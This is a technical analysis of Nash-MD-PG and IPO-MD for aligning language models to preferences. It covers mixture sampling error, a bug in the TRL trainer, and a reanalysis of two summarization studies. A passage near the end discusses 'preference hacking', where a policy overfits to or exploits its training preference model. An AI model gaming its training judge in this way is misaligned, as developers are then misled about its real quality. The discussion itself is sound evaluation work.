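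Self-play with regularization strength τ/(1−β) would produce the same mixture without ever sampling from it. Dividing the resulting policy's log ratios by 1−β and normalizing would then give the stationary policy of Nash-MD-PG. In theory, then, self-play can reach the same kind of solution as Nash-MD-PG with a constant β. Munos and colleagues did not expect self-play to have last-iterate convergence even in tabular form, but later proofs for mirror descent show that regularized self-play does. Whether the mixture has any advantage in neural-network training is therefore an empirical question.

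### IPO-MD puts the mixture into a contrastive loss

Calandriello and colleagues use the same mixture in a different training objective, based on identity preference optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues introduced in 2023. IPO compares the log ratios of two responses:

ρ(y, y') = log(π(y)/μ(y)) − log(π(y')/μ(y'))

If people prefer y, the loss is (ρ(y, y') − 1/(2τ))². Reducing it usually makes y more likely relative to y', until ρ(y, y') reaches 1/(2τ). The gradient passes through both responses, which makes the loss contrastive, whereas Nash-MD-PG updates only the policy's own response.

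Since y wins with probability P(y ≻ y') and loses otherwise, the average target for ρ(y, y') is

(P(y ≻ y') − 1/2)/τ

In the three-response cycle with τ = 0.5, this sets a target log-ratio advantage of 0.8 for a over b, for b over c and for c over a. The three advantages must sum to zero, so no policy can meet all the targets. Minimizing the squared error produces a compromise that depends on how often each pair occurs.

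To find the compromise, suppose that both responses come independently from a distribution q, and let h(y) = log(π(y)/μ(y)). Setting the derivative of the average loss with respect to h(y) to zero gives

h(y) − Σ q(y')h(y') = (P(y ≻ q) − 1/2)/τ

and therefore π(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ q)/τ). The policy is the regularized best reply to whatever distribution supplied the pairs. With a fixed dataset, as in the original IPO, q never changes. Online IPO instead samples both responses from the current policy and applies a stop-gradient to the sampling. Then q = π, and the stationary policy is the equilibrium π*.

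IPO-MD samples both responses from the geometric mixture, so its stationary policy satisfies the same condition as that of Nash-MD-PG, provided the two algorithms use the same τ and β. The result on τ/(1−β) therefore applies to IPO-MD as well. In the hyperparameter search by Calandriello and colleagues, the best value of τ was 1 for both online IPO and IPO-MD but 0.008 for Nash-MD-PG, so the trained models were not optimized toward the same policy.

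In theory, τ = 1 is very restrictive, because the exact stationary policy can change the odds between two whole responses by a factor of at most e, about 2.7. For online IPO, this means π* can beat μ in at most 73% of comparisons, according to the preference model. Calandriello and colleagues chose checkpoints by win rate without checking convergence, so their models may not be close to the stationary policy.

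### The gradients agree only in self-play

At β = 0, the average gradients of online IPO and Nash-MD-PG are equal up to a positive constant factor. Online IPO is therefore a form of self-play, although it looks like supervised learning on pairs. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* describes online IPO as a policy gradient in which each of the two responses provides a baseline for the other. Because of this equivalence, the paper's convergence results extend to online IPO.

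When β > 0, the gradients differ because Nash-MD-PG weights each response by its probability under π, while IPO-MD weights it by its probability under the mixture. If a response has probability 0.001 under π and 0.1 under μ, then with β = 0.5 its weight in the mixture is 0.01 before normalization, ten times its weight under π. IPO-MD therefore continues to train on responses that the current policy now rarely generates.

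The formula that Calandriello and colleagues give for the IPO-MD gradient needs a correction. Their derivation sets the average of ∇ log π(y) to zero when y comes from the mixture. This is true when y comes from π, but for the mixture the average is ∇ log Z/(1−β), because the normalizing sum Z also changes with π. The correct gradient, up to a constant factor, is the average over the mixture of

∇ log π(y) · [P(y ≻ m) − 1/2 − τ(h(y) − h̄)]

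where h̄ is the average log ratio under the mixture. Without h̄, the gradient would generally not vanish at the shared stationary point. The correction does not affect training, which differentiates the loss directly, or the conclusion that the stationary points coincide.

Contrastive updates may also be less noisy. When both responses come from π, the contrastive gradient is the average of two estimates that differ only in which response plays which role. The two estimates have the same mean and variance, so averaging them cannot increase the variance, and at least halves it if they are not positively correlated. Calandriello and colleagues prove that the variance falls under a condition on the policy and the preferences, but that condition implies that it at least halves. Their comparison uses a non-contrastive estimate that includes the opponent's log ratio, which Nash-MD-PG omits, so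 it does not prove that online IPO is less noisy than Nash-MD-PG.

Zhou and colleagues show that they can recover exact updates by drawing the pair uniformly from all responses and a separate opponent from the current policy. When the policy is a table of logits, the average gradient then no longer multiplies each score by the response's probability, and a suitable learning rate reproduces the updates of their extragradient method. With text, though, uniform sampling would mostly produce random strings of tokens.

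The link between online IPO and the game depends on the squared loss. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on similar pairs but uses a logistic loss that assumes the Bradley-Terry model. With two responses and P(y₁ ≻ y₂) = 0.9, online IPO settles at a log-ratio difference of 0.4/τ, which is also the equilibrium value, while online DPO settles at (log 9)/τ, or about 2.2/τ. As the win probability approaches one, the IPO difference approaches 1/(2τ), while the DPO difference grows without bound. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), which adapts IPO-MD to safety training, cites this bound as a reason IPO is less prone to over-optimization. Calandriello and colleagues prove that with two responses, the equilibrium is stationary for online DPO only when the responses are equally preferred.

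### Decaying β or deploying the mixture

Munos and colleagues suggest letting β fall to zero during training, which would bring Nash-MD-PG closer to the theorem and move the stationary policy towards π*. But as β shrinks, the mixture dampens circling less, so the largest safe step size also falls. In the exact calculation, lowering β from 0.5 to zero reduces it from about 16τ to 4τ, so a learning rate that was safe at first may become too large. If β starts at 0.125, the reduction is only from about 5.2τ to 4τ.

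The schedule in Theorem 1, βₜ = 2/(t+2), would reach 0.125 at step 14 and 0.01 at step 198. If each training step counted as one iteration, a run of 10,000 steps would use a mixture weight below 1% for about 98% of its steps and would be almost indistinguishable from self-play. A slower decay would keep the weight larger for longer, but the theorem does not cover it when β no longer equals ητ.

There is some evidence from small games that removing regularization can backfire. *Which Nash Equilibrium?* (2026) studies a method that pulls its policy toward a fixed reference, or magnet, in Kuhn poker. It reports that weakening the magnet moves the solution closer to the intended one, but below a strength of about 0.2, the policy becomes much easier to exploit because it starts to cycle. This is only partly comparable to Nash-MD-PG because the experiment weakens the penalty itself, while decaying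 β leaves τ unchanged.

The other remedy is to keep β constant and deploy the mixture instead of the trained policy. The mixture is the equilibrium for a desired strength τ if the policy is trained with the smaller strength τ(1−β). In the three-response cycle, training with strength 0.25 and β = 0.5 produces the policy (0.662, 0.135, 0.203), and its mixture with μ is exactly the equilibrium for strength 0.5, (0.647, 0.207, 0.146).

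Deploying the mixture means running both models for every token, which roughly doubles the computation for generating text and the memory for parameters. Sampling whole responses exactly from the mixture is impractical, so a deployed system would have to approximate it and would lose the exact guarantee. Developers could avoid these problems by training with self-play at the desired regularization strength, because its stationary policy is the same equilibrium.

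The mixture also loses to the trained policy. The trained policy is proportional to m(y) exp(βP(y ≻ m)/τ), so it favours responses that do well against the mixture and wins at least half the time. In the original example with τ = 0.5 and β = 0.5, it wins 51.4% of comparisons. Developers who choose models by direct comparison would therefore tend to pick the trained policy, even though only the mixture is an exact equilibrium.

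## Sampling from the mixture one token at a time

Each training step of Nash-MD-PG requires an opponent's response drawn from the geometric mixture of two language models, which cannot be sampled directly. Munos and colleagues therefore mix the models' next-token distributions instead of their probabilities for whole responses. This token-level mixture is easy to sample, but it differs from the sequence-level mixture in the theorem, and the difference can grow with response length.

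### Why exact sampling has to look ahead

A language model writes one token at a time. The current policy gives a possible next token v the probability π(v|s), where s is the text so far, and the probability of a whole response is the product of these numbers. In the sequence-level mixture, m(y) = π(y)^(1−β) μ(y)^β / Z, the numerator takes little compute for any given response y, since each model can score a finished text in one pass. The normalizer Z is hard to compute because it sums the numerator over all responses.

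Generating the response token by token doesn't remove this obstacle. After the text s, the exact mixture chooses the next token v with probability

m(v|s) ∝ π(v|s)^(1−β) μ(v|s)^β · V(s, v)

V(s, v) is a sum over every possible continuation after v. Each term is the continuation's probability under π raised to the power 1−β, times its probability under μ raised to the power β. The sum is 1 if the two models assign the same probabilities to the rest of the response, and smaller if they differ. Choosing the first token correctly therefore requires accounting for how much the models' probabilities will differ hundreds of tokens later.

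### The substitute

Munos and colleagues leave out V. At each position, the policy and μ each compute logits for the next token from the prompt and the text so far. The sampler averages these logits, with weight 1−β on the policy and β on μ, then applies softmax, draws a token and appends it to the text. It repeats this until the response ends. Suppose β = 0.125 and only two tokens are possible. If the policy gives them 80% and 20% and μ gives them 50% each, the mixed distribution is about 77% and 23%.

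In terms of probabilities, the token-level mixture m̃ is

m̃(v|s) = π(v|s)^(1−β) μ(v|s)^β / z(s)

where z(s) is the sum of the numerators over the vocabulary. That sum has 50,000 terms, which is no trouble for a computer.

Munos and colleagues note that these normalizers depend on which tokens are sampled, so their product generally differs from the single constant Z. They leave analyzing the difference to future work. Calandriello and colleagues sample the same way for IPO-MD and also note that the two mixtures are not equivalent. In June 2026, *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* still referred readers to Munos and colleagues' appendix for a practical sampler. The basic error formula, however, takes only a few lines to derive.

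### Where the error comes from

Multiply the token-level probabilities along a response y, and let W(y) be the product of all the normalizers z(s) on the way. Then

m̃(y) = π(y)^(1−β) μ(y)^β / W(y)

and comparing this with the sequence-level mixture gives

m(y) = m̃(y) · W(y) / Z

The two mixtures agree only if W(y) is the same for every response that they can produce.

Each normalizer z(s) is at most 1, because the weighted geometric mean a^(1−β) b^β of two probabilities a and b is at most their weighted arithmetic mean (1−β)a + βb, and the arithmetic means sum to 1 over the vocabulary. For β strictly between 0 and 1, z(s) equals 1 only when the models have identical next-token distributions, and it gets smaller as they disagree more. W(y) is therefore low for responses where the models disagree at many positions, so token-level sampling, which ignores W(y), produces these responses too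 often.

Take β = 0.5 and responses of two tokens. Both models choose the first token, A or B, with equal probability. After A they agree about the second token. After B, the policy gives the tokens C and D probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while μ gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The normalizer after B is

√(0.9 × 0.1) + √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.6

and the other normalizers are 1.

| Response | Token-level probability | W | Product | Sequence-level probability |
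|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then anything | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| B, then C | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.1875 |
| B, then D | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.1875 |

The products sum to Z = 0.8, and dividing each by Z gives the last column. Token-level sampling picks A half the time because the first-token probabilities don't distinguish A from B. The exact mixture picks A 62.5% of the time because the two policies differ on what follows B, which lowers the weight of sequences that start with B.

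The exact mixture minimizes a weighted sum of divergences, (1−β) KL(p, π) + β KL(p, μ), over whole responses, while the token-level mixture minimizes it greedily at each position. Over whole responses, the token-level mixture's weighted sum is 0.255, compared with 0.223 for the exact mixture.

### How the error grows

The effects of disagreements between the policy and μ multiply along a response, so even small disagreements can make token-level sampling differ from the exact mixture. Suppose that 100 tokens follow B, and at each of them the policy splits its probability 57% to 43% between two options while μ splits it 43% to 57%. The normalizer at each token is 0.990, and the product of all 100 is 0.37. The exact mixture now gives B a probability of only 27%, while token-level sampling still gives it 50%.

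A smaller β reduces the error, and there is none at β = 0 or β = 1, where the mixture is simply one of the two models. In the same example with β = 0.125, the exact mixture picks B 39% of the time. For small β, approximately,

log W(y) ≈ −β × (sum of the next-token KL divergences of π from μ along y)

If these sums differ by 10 between two responses and β = 0.125, token-level sampling distorts their relative probability by a factor of about 3.5.

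The formula also implies a length bias. If every normalizer is 0.99, W is 0.61 for a response of 50 tokens and 0.37 for one of 100, so the token-level mixture overweights the longer response by a factor of 1.65 relative to the exact mixture. Dropping W therefore removes the exact mixture's bias towards shorter responses, which some developers might prefer.

During training, the models disagree mainly where training has changed the policy, so the token-level opponent generates such passages more often than the exact one would. The effect on win rates depends on the preference model. In the two-token example, the mixtures differ by 0.125 in total variation, so no response's win rate can change by more than 12.5 percentage points. If responses that begin with A are as hard to beat as those that begin with B, the win rates don't change.

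The substitution also alters the stationary point of Nash-MD-PG. With the exact mixture and a constant β, the mixture is the equilibrium of the game with regularization strength τ/(1−β). Repeating that calculation with the token-level mixture gives

m̃(y) ∝ (μ(y)/W(y)) · exp((1−β) P(y ≻ m̃)/τ)

This is the equilibrium condition for a different reference policy, one proportional to μ(y)/W(y), which favors responses that pass through disagreements. Since W depends on the trained policy, this reference changes during training, and the uniqueness proof for a fixed μ no longer applies. IPO-MD has the same problem because its policy settles at the best reply to the distribution that supplies the pairs. Letting β approach zero would remove the problem in both algorithms, because W would then approach 1 for every response.

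### Correcting the samples

The sampler already has both models' logits at each position, so it can calculate z(s) with little extra computation and multiply the values along the response to get W(y). Using W(y) as an importance weight corrects the samples by giving less weight to responses that token-level sampling produces too often. In the two-token example, a response that starts with A would count fully and one that starts with B would count for 0.6. This works only if the sampler draws from the unmodified mixed distribution. A temperature other than 1, or a rule that drops unlikely tokens, would require a different weight.

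Nash-MD-PG could use such weights even with one opponent response y' per prompt, by multiplying the whole gradient estimate, including the KL term, by W(y'). Because the policy's own response is drawn independently of y', the average for a given prompt would be Z times the gradient against the exact mixture. This gradient has the right direction, but prompts on which the models disagree more get smaller steps. Munos and colleagues do not apply this correction.

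The weakness of weighting the responses is variance. If the normalizer at each position is 1 or 0.6 with equal probability, independently of the others, its average is 0.8 and its average square is 0.68. Each token then multiplies the effective sample size by 0.8²/0.68, or about 0.94. After 100 tokens, 1,000 weighted responses are equivalent to only about two unweighted ones, because a few large weights dominate the average. If the normalizer is instead 1 or 0.98, the same 1,000 responses are equivalent to about 990. The effective sample size falls exponentially with length in both cases, but much more slowly in the second.

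Rejection sampling can also draw exact samples from the sequence-level mixture. Because W(y) is never above 1, the sampler can generate a response from the token-level mixture, keep it with probability W(y), and otherwise start again. It can also draw its random threshold in advance and stop as soon as the running product falls below that threshold, which avoids finishing responses that it would reject.

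On average this takes 1/Z attempts. An earlier identity shows that −log Z is the smallest possible value of (1−β) KL(p, π) + β KL(p, μ), and choosing p = π gives

1/Z ≤ exp(β KL(π, μ))

With β = 0.125, a policy whose divergence from μ is 10 needs at most 3.5 attempts on average. The limit rises to about 43 at a divergence of 30, and to about 2,500 at 62.5, the largest possible divergence for the equilibrium when τ = 0.008. Calandriello and colleagues call sampling from the exact mixture "not feasible", which is fair for a policy far from μ but too strong for one close to it.

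Rejection can be wasteful even when the token-level mixture has no error. If all responses have 100 tokens and every normalizer is 0.9, the weights are equal, so the two mixtures are the same, but the procedure would keep only about one response in 38,000.

### The same shortcut outside Nash-MD

Logit mixing can also adjust a finished model without retraining it. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) introduces DeRa, which combines the logits of a reference model and an aligned one with weights 1−λ and λ. For ordinary RLHF, the exact solution is proportional to μ(y) exp(r(y)/τ). The sequence-level mixture of this solution with μ is therefore proportional to μ(y) exp(λr(y)/τ), which is the solution for a penalty of strength τ/λ. With λ = 1−β, this is the same rescaling as for the Nash-MD mixture.

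DeRa lets developers try several penalty strengths after training only one model. The relation to τ/λ is exact for whole responses, but DeRa samples token by token, so the error formula above also applies to it.

Unlike Nash-MD, DeRa also allows λ above 1, which extrapolates beyond the aligned model to imitate a weaker penalty. The inequality for the normalizers then reverses and every z(s) is at least 1, so token-level sampling gives too *little* weight to responses on which the models disagree. The weights also have no fixed upper limit, so the simple acceptance rule no longer works.

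Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps, pose a similar problem. According to *DeRaDiff* (2026), the mixture of final outputs is intractable because evaluating it would require a sum over all the intermediate states. The method therefore mixes the two models' distributions at each denoising step. The paper reports that values of λ between 0 and 1 are the most stable and perform best. This supports stepwise mixing as a way to generate good outputs, but doesn't show that the samples follow the intended distribution.

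A direct test for language models would take little compute. One could generate responses from the token-level mixture, record W(y) for each, and report how much it varies. Little variation would mean the two mixtures are nearly the same for those models and prompts.

### What the opponent costs

DeRa takes twice the decoding time and memory of a single model. In Nash-MD-PG, this doubling affects only the opponent's response. If both responses have n tokens, the policy's response takes n forward passes and the opponent's takes 2n, one from each model per token. Self-play takes 2n in total, so using the mixture requires 50% more computation to generate text. Running the two models on separate processors can avoid much of the added delay. The rest of the training step takes about the same work as in self-play, since the gradient does not pass through the opponent's response and the KL penalty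 already requires scoring the policy's response with μ.

Memory is a bigger problem. Training with a KL penalty already keeps a copy of μ, but scoring finished text takes less memory than generating it. During generation, each model also stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens in a key-value cache. For a seven-billion-parameter model with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and standard attention, this cache takes about half a megabyte per token at two bytes per number. For 64 opponent responses of 500 tokens each, that is about 17 gigabytes per model, on top of the weights.

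*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) avoids the doubling at deployment by training a single model to match the mixed next-token distribution. This model still has the token-level error because its target is the token-level mixture. The approach suits a finished pair of models better than Nash-MD training, where the policy changes at every step and the single model would soon be out of date.

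A more practical option is to train adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a frozen model. Switching them off turns the policy back into μ, so one copy of the large model can produce both sets of logits, although it still has to run twice per token.

### The trainer in TRL

TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for fine-tuning language models, includes an implementation of Nash-MD. Daniele Calandriello, a co-author of the original paper, helped contribute it. Hugging Face's *Nash-MD Trainer* describes the settings, whose names can be confusing. `beta` is the weight of the KL penalty, written τ here, and `mixture_coef` is the mixing weight for the logits.

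The default for `mixture_coef` is 0.5. The documentation does not specify which of the two models it weights. The distinction doesn't matter at 0.5, but someone who wants β = 0.125 should check the code first, since the wrong reading would give μ a weight of 87.5%. The default is higher than the two values that Calandriello and colleagues tried, 0.125 and 0.25, and in the two-token example the sampling error is larger at 0.5 than at either. A user can lower β during training by supplying a list of values, one per epoch.

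Other defaults include a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, three epochs, a batch size of eight per device and a limit of 64 new tokens per response, which keeps the product of normalizers from running over hundreds of tokens. The sampling temperature is 0.9, which slightly sharpens the distributions, so the responses don't come exactly from the token-level mixture either. In the documentation's example, training a model with half a billion parameters takes about three hours on eight GPUs.

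The logged loss has the two parts of Nash-MD-PG, a policy-gradient term for the comparison and a KL term for the distance from μ. Unlike the original design, the example uses a reward model that gives each response a single score, and the trainer derives a win probability from the two scores. Preferences derived from single scores can't form cycles, and representing cycles is the main reason for using a preference model.

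In April 2025, Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* also listed a `judge` option, which could compare two responses directly. The August 2026 constructor lacks it, so training on cyclic preferences would require an older version or changes to the code.

The trainer has also moved from the library's main part to its experimental one. Hugging Face's *Experimental* warns that anything there may change or disappear in any release without notice, and advises against relying on it in production. In August 2026, Hugging Face's *TRL* also labeled its trainers for online DPO and for PPO, long a standard algorithm for RLHF, as experimental, so the move is not a judgment on Nash-MD in particular.

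*NashMD trainer sampling policy wrong*, a report by GitHub user zhourunlong, describes an older bug in version 0.13.0 that affects how to interpret results from this software. When a user trained an adapter without supplying a separate reference model, the code failed to switch the adapter off before building the mixture. It therefore combined the policy's logits with an identical set, which gives the policy's own distribution for any value of `mixture_coef`. Such a run is self-play, even though it is labelled Nash-MD. One sign of the bug in the logs is that the policy's average win probability against this opponent stays near 50% however much the policy improves.

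## The summarization experiments of 2023 and 2024

Two Google DeepMind studies of text summarization were the first to test Nash-MD-PG on language models. Munos and colleagues introduced the algorithm and posted their results in December 2023, and Calandriello and colleagues compared it with other algorithms in March 2024. Both studies trained a T5X-L model with 770 million parameters, small by current standards, and replaced human judges with PaLM 2, a large Google model from 2023. A small mixture weight gave the best model in the first study, while Nash-MD-PG performed worse than two other algorithms in the second.

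### Training the preference model and the policies

Munos and colleagues used a training set of 92,820 human comparisons of summaries from TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts. Each comparison had a post, a preferred summary and a rejected one.

The preference model started as a language model prompted to act as an expert rater and choose between two summaries. The researchers converted one of its output scores into a probability, which they fitted to the human choices. They tried models with 110 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. Accuracy rose with size, but the gain from 3 to 11 billion was small, so they continued with 3 billion. They also trained a reward model of the same size, which scored each summary separately and used the Bradley-Terry formula.

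On a test set of high-confidence human judgements, the preference model's agreement with people peaked at about 78%, compared with 76% for the reward model. This is weak evidence for the pairwise approach, because the paper gives no error range for the difference and both figures are the highest points of curves measured on the test set itself. The preference model may also be more accurate because it reads both summaries and can compare their details, even if human preferences contain no cycles.

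The supervised fine-tuned model was both the starting point and the reference policy μ. The researchers trained all the game-based models for 10,000 steps with τ = 0.008, chosen from four values. They swept β from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.125 and kept all other settings, including the learning rate, the same for every model. They trained the RLHF baseline against the reward model, also for 10,000 steps, with τ = 0.05, chosen from five values. The two values of τ are not comparable because rewards and win rates have different scales.

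For the main evaluation, PaLM 2 Large read a text with two summaries and answered 1 or 2 to choose the better one. Each win rate comes from 2,000 such samples, so its 95% confidence interval is at most ±2.3 percentage points. The description of the procedure does not mention showing each pair in both orders. If one model's summary always came first, any bias PaLM 2 had towards the first or second position would shift the win rate.

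According to Calandriello and colleagues, both studies took their evaluation texts from XSum, a collection of news articles. The preference model was trained on judgements about Reddit posts, so the evaluation also tested how well it generalized to another kind of text.

### Win rates by mixture weight

The published tables list the win rate of the *column* model over the *row* model. A reader who reversed the two would conclude that the starting model beats almost everything. The table below rearranges the results by β. The two middle columns show the regularized payoff under the preference model used in training, estimated from 1,000 comparisons with a margin of error of up to ±3.2 points. The last two show PaLM 2's judgements.

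| β | Training payoff against μ | Training payoff against RLHF | PaLM 2 win rate over RLHF | PaLM 2 win rate over self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 98.1% | 74.1% | 48.9% | 50.0% |
| 0.125 | 98.6% | 76.9% | 59.8% | 59.2% |
| 0.25 | 98.3% | 75.2% | 51.9% | 50.4% |
| 0.375 | 98.2% | 74.4% | 56.1% | 54.5% |
| 0.5 | 97.9% | 66.1% | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| 0.625 | 97.0% | 45.0% | 43.6% | 45.1% |
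| 0.75 | 96.7% | 34.0% | 28.4% | 31.0% |
| 1 (always against μ) | 93.3% | 16.7% | 14.8% | 21.1% |

The clearest result was that performance against RLHF fell steadily under both judges as the mixture weight β increased from 0.5. The model trained only against μ lost to RLHF about 85% of the time.

The model with β = 0.125 beat each of the other 13 entrants in comparisons judged by PaLM 2, including RLHF, the other mixture weights and the Nash-EMA models. Its narrowest win, 53.0% against β = 0.375, was outside the sampling margin. It also beat every other entrant under the training payoff, but its leads of about three points over β = 0.25 and β = 0.375 were within the sampling margin for that measure.

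An equilibrium policy should win at least half the time against every opponent, as the β = 0.125 model did here. But the opponents were a fixed set of models, and none had been trained specifically to beat it. A stronger test would freeze the model and train a new opponent against it. The opponent's final payoff would give a lower bound on how exploitable the model is.

### Whether intermediate weights beat self-play

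Munos and colleagues conclude that values of β from 0.125 to 0.375 consistently outperform both self-play and training against μ alone. The evidence is convincing for μ but less so for self-play. At β = 0.25, the model beat self-play in 50.4% of comparisons and RLHF in 51.9%, both within the margin of ±2.3 points, so it effectively tied with self-play. The other two intermediate weights beat self-play.

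The win rate against RLHF also rises and falls oddly as β increases, from 48.9% at β = 0 to 59.8% at 0.125, 51.9% at 0.25, 56.1% at 0.375 and 50.1% at 0.5. Two win rates must differ by about 3.1 points to exceed sampling error at the 95% level. The drop of 7.9 points and the following rise of 4.2 both exceed this, so the limited number of PaLM 2 judgements is unlikely to explain them.

There is no obvious reason why the true effect of β should go up and down like this, and variation between training runs is a more plausible explanation. Two runs with identical settings but different random seeds train on different batches and sample different responses, which produces somewhat different models. The study reports only one model for each β, so the effect of β can't be separated from this variation.

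The comparison with self-play is especially vulnerable to chance because every mixture model faced the same self-play model. If that one run happened to go poorly, all the mixture weights would look better than they should. The best of several runs also tends to have been lucky, so the nine-point lead at β = 0.125 probably overstates the likely advantage in a repeat experiment.

The training payoff shows no such unevenness. Between β = 0 and β = 0.375, the payoff against RLHF stays between 74.1% and 76.9%, a spread within sampling error, while PaLM 2's win rates for the same four models range from 48.9% to 59.8%. The models did about equally well on the preference model used in training, but differed in ways that affected mainly PaLM 2's judgments. Random differences between runs could easily produce this pattern, because training does little to correct features that barely affect its objective.

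In theory, exact self-play in the regularized game ends at the equilibrium π*, against which no opponent can have a payoff above 50%. The β = 0.125 model had a payoff of 54.7% against the self-play model, with a margin of error of 3.2 points. If this estimate is right, the self-play run had not reached the equilibrium, because of too little training, a limitation of the network or poor generalization to the test texts. The advantage of β = 0.125 would then come from how training progressed in 10,000 steps rather than from a better stationary point, since in theory a constant positive β has a stationary point slightly off the equilibrium.

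### The training preference and PaLM 2 disagree

Self-play beat RLHF by 74.1% to 25.9% under the regularized training preference but lost by 48.9% to 51.1% when PaLM 2 was the judge, a difference within sampling error. The first result alone would suggest that self-play was far better than RLHF.

Evaluation by the preference model favored the game-based methods because they had been trained on its preferences for 10,000 steps, while RLHF had been trained on a separate reward model. Switching to the outside judge lowered their scores against RLHF by 16 to 25 points for β up to 0.5 and changed them by one to six points for larger β.

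Random errors in PaLM 2's judgments cannot fully explain these results, because they would pull every win rate towards 50%. They could reduce 74.1% to about 60%, but the scores at β = 0.625, 0.75 and 1 moved further below 50%. Part of what the low-β models learned was therefore probably specific to the training preference model. Earlier calculations showed how sensitive the equilibrium is to errors in that model when τ is small, and here it was only 0.008.

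The two scores also measure slightly different quantities. The training payoff includes both models' penalties for KL divergence from μ, while PaLM 2's win rate does not. If RLHF's KL divergence from μ were ten units larger than self-play's, this alone would raise self-play's payoff by eight points. A difference of about 31 units would account for the whole 25-point gap. The table does not separate the effect of the penalties from the rest of the gap, so it is unclear how much of the gap reflects overfitting to the preference model.

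PaLM 2 is a useful outside check because it is much larger than the model used in training and had not been fine-tuned on the TL;DR comparisons in this study. But it is not a substitute for human judgement, since its ratings may be biased by length or style, and the study did not include a human evaluation of the trained models.

### Why training against the starting model failed

The model with β = 1 had the lowest payoff against μ of all the trained models, 93.3%, even though it was trained only to beat μ. The β = 0.125 model, which was not trained solely against μ, reached 98.6%.

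Munos and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to exploit the preference model by overfitting to μ as its opponent, which they call "preference hacking". Such overfitting should produce a high payoff against μ under the training preference and a lower win rate against μ under PaLM 2, but the figures were 93.3% and 94.3%, respectively. (Their discussion gives 94% as the model's win rate against self-play, but in the table this is its win rate against μ, and its win rate against self-play is 21.1%.)

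The model had probably not come close to maximizing its objective, which is a simpler explanation and fits the numbers better. Some of the shortfall could come from a difference between the training and evaluation texts, but that difference also applied to the other models.

Progress may be slow because μ soon becomes too easy to beat. Once the policy wins 93% of comparisons, most of its summaries receive a preference close to one, so the policy has to learn from small differences between those preferences. With the fixed baseline of 1/2, the preference term then averages about 0.43, instead of zero as in self-play, which makes the gradient noisier. Comparisons against an opponent of similar strength also give more information about which summaries are better.

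The same problem should affect intermediate weights less, since a larger β makes the opponent more like μ. The poor results at high β may therefore partly reflect slow learning with shared settings. A baseline equal to the current average win rate, or a longer run with another learning rate, might have narrowed the differences, but the study did not test either change.

### One apparent cycle

In PaLM 2's table, the β = 0.5, RLHF and self-play models are effectively tied. Their win rates form a cycle, in which the β = 0.5 model beat RLHF (50.1%), RLHF beat self-play (51.1%), and self-play beat the β = 0.5 model (50.1%), but all three are well within the sampling margin.

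Leaving aside the Nash-EMA models, the other entrants can be ranked without contradiction:

1. β = 0.125
2. β = 0.375
3. β = 0.25
4. β = 0.5, RLHF and self-play, roughly tied
5. β = 0.625
6. β = 0.75
7. β = 1
8. The supervised fine-tuned model

Each model beat every model ranked below it, although some margins near the top were too small to be reliable. Under the training payoff, the same ten models form a strict order with no cycles.

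A single Bradley-Terry score per model still doesn't fit PaLM 2's results perfectly. RLHF and self-play nearly tied with each other, so their scores should be almost equal, and each should beat the β = 1 model about equally often. But RLHF beat it 85.2% of the time and self-play only 78.9%, a difference well beyond sampling error. Individual summaries could still follow the Bradley-Terry model, because each model produces many different summaries, and averaging win rates over them can create such a mismatch even when one score per summary explains every comparison.

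The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether intransitive preferences matter. Averaging over texts and samples could hide cycles between individual summaries. Detecting them would require repeated comparisons among the same three or more summaries, but the tables contain only averages over whole models.

### The second study and its results

Calandriello and colleagues compared Nash-MD-PG with five other algorithms: two of their own (online IPO and IPO-MD), online DPO, an online version of SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration, which uses a hinge loss on pairs), and RLHF with a reward model, which the paper calls RL.

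The policy, preference model and reward model were the same sizes as before, and the preference and reward models were again trained on the 92,820 TL;DR comparisons. The policies were trained on XSum prompts for up to 30,000 steps, three times as long as in the first study. With 32 prompts per step and 16 Google TPU chips, 20,000 steps took about a day.

The researchers chose settings for each algorithm separately and then trained three models per algorithm with different random seeds. For every pair of algorithms, PaLM 2 compared each of the three models on one side with each of the three on the other, using 2,000 prompts per comparison. The published table lists the average of these nine win rates for the row algorithm over the column algorithm, the reverse of the layout in the first study. The results for Nash-MD-PG were as follows:

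| Opponent | Nash-MD-PG win rate | Standard deviation over nine comparisons | Opponent's chosen τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online IPO | 37.9% | 3.0 points | 1 |
| IPO-MD | 39.2% | 2.6 points | 1 |
| Online DPO | 48.0% | 4.1 points | 5 |
| Online SLiC | 47.9% | 2.9 points | 10 |
| RL | 72.9% | 2.0 points | 0.05 |

The nine comparisons are not independent, since they involve only three models from each algorithm. Dividing the standard deviation by √3 gives a rough standard error for the average. For online IPO this is about 1.7 points, so the 12-point deficit is clear. For online DPO it is about 2.4 points, more than the two-point deficit, so Nash-MD-PG and online DPO were level. Nash-MD-PG and SLiC were also level, within reasonable error.

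Across these seeds, comparisons involving Nash-MD-PG had standard deviations of 2.0 to 4.1 points, of which sampling accounts for about one point. In the first study, the five models with β between 0 and 0.5 had win rates over RLHF with a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. Variation between seeds could therefore explain much of the difference between those models, though perhaps not all of it. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different settings and training lengths.

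### What separate tuning allows one to conclude

Both studies compared Nash-MD-PG, with τ = 0.008 and β = 0.125, against a baseline that maximized a reward with τ = 0.05. Nash-MD-PG won 59.8% of comparisons in the first study and 72.9% in the second. In the 2024 conference version of their paper, Munos and colleagues give tuning as a possible reason for differences between the studies. They used the same settings for all the game-based algorithms and did not try to optimize them, while Calandriello and colleagues tuned each algorithm.

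Shared settings make it easier to attribute a difference to β, but they may suit some values of β better than others. Tuning each algorithm separately gives it a chance to reach its best result, provided that the search is equally thorough for all. Neither approach alone shows which algorithm is better in general.

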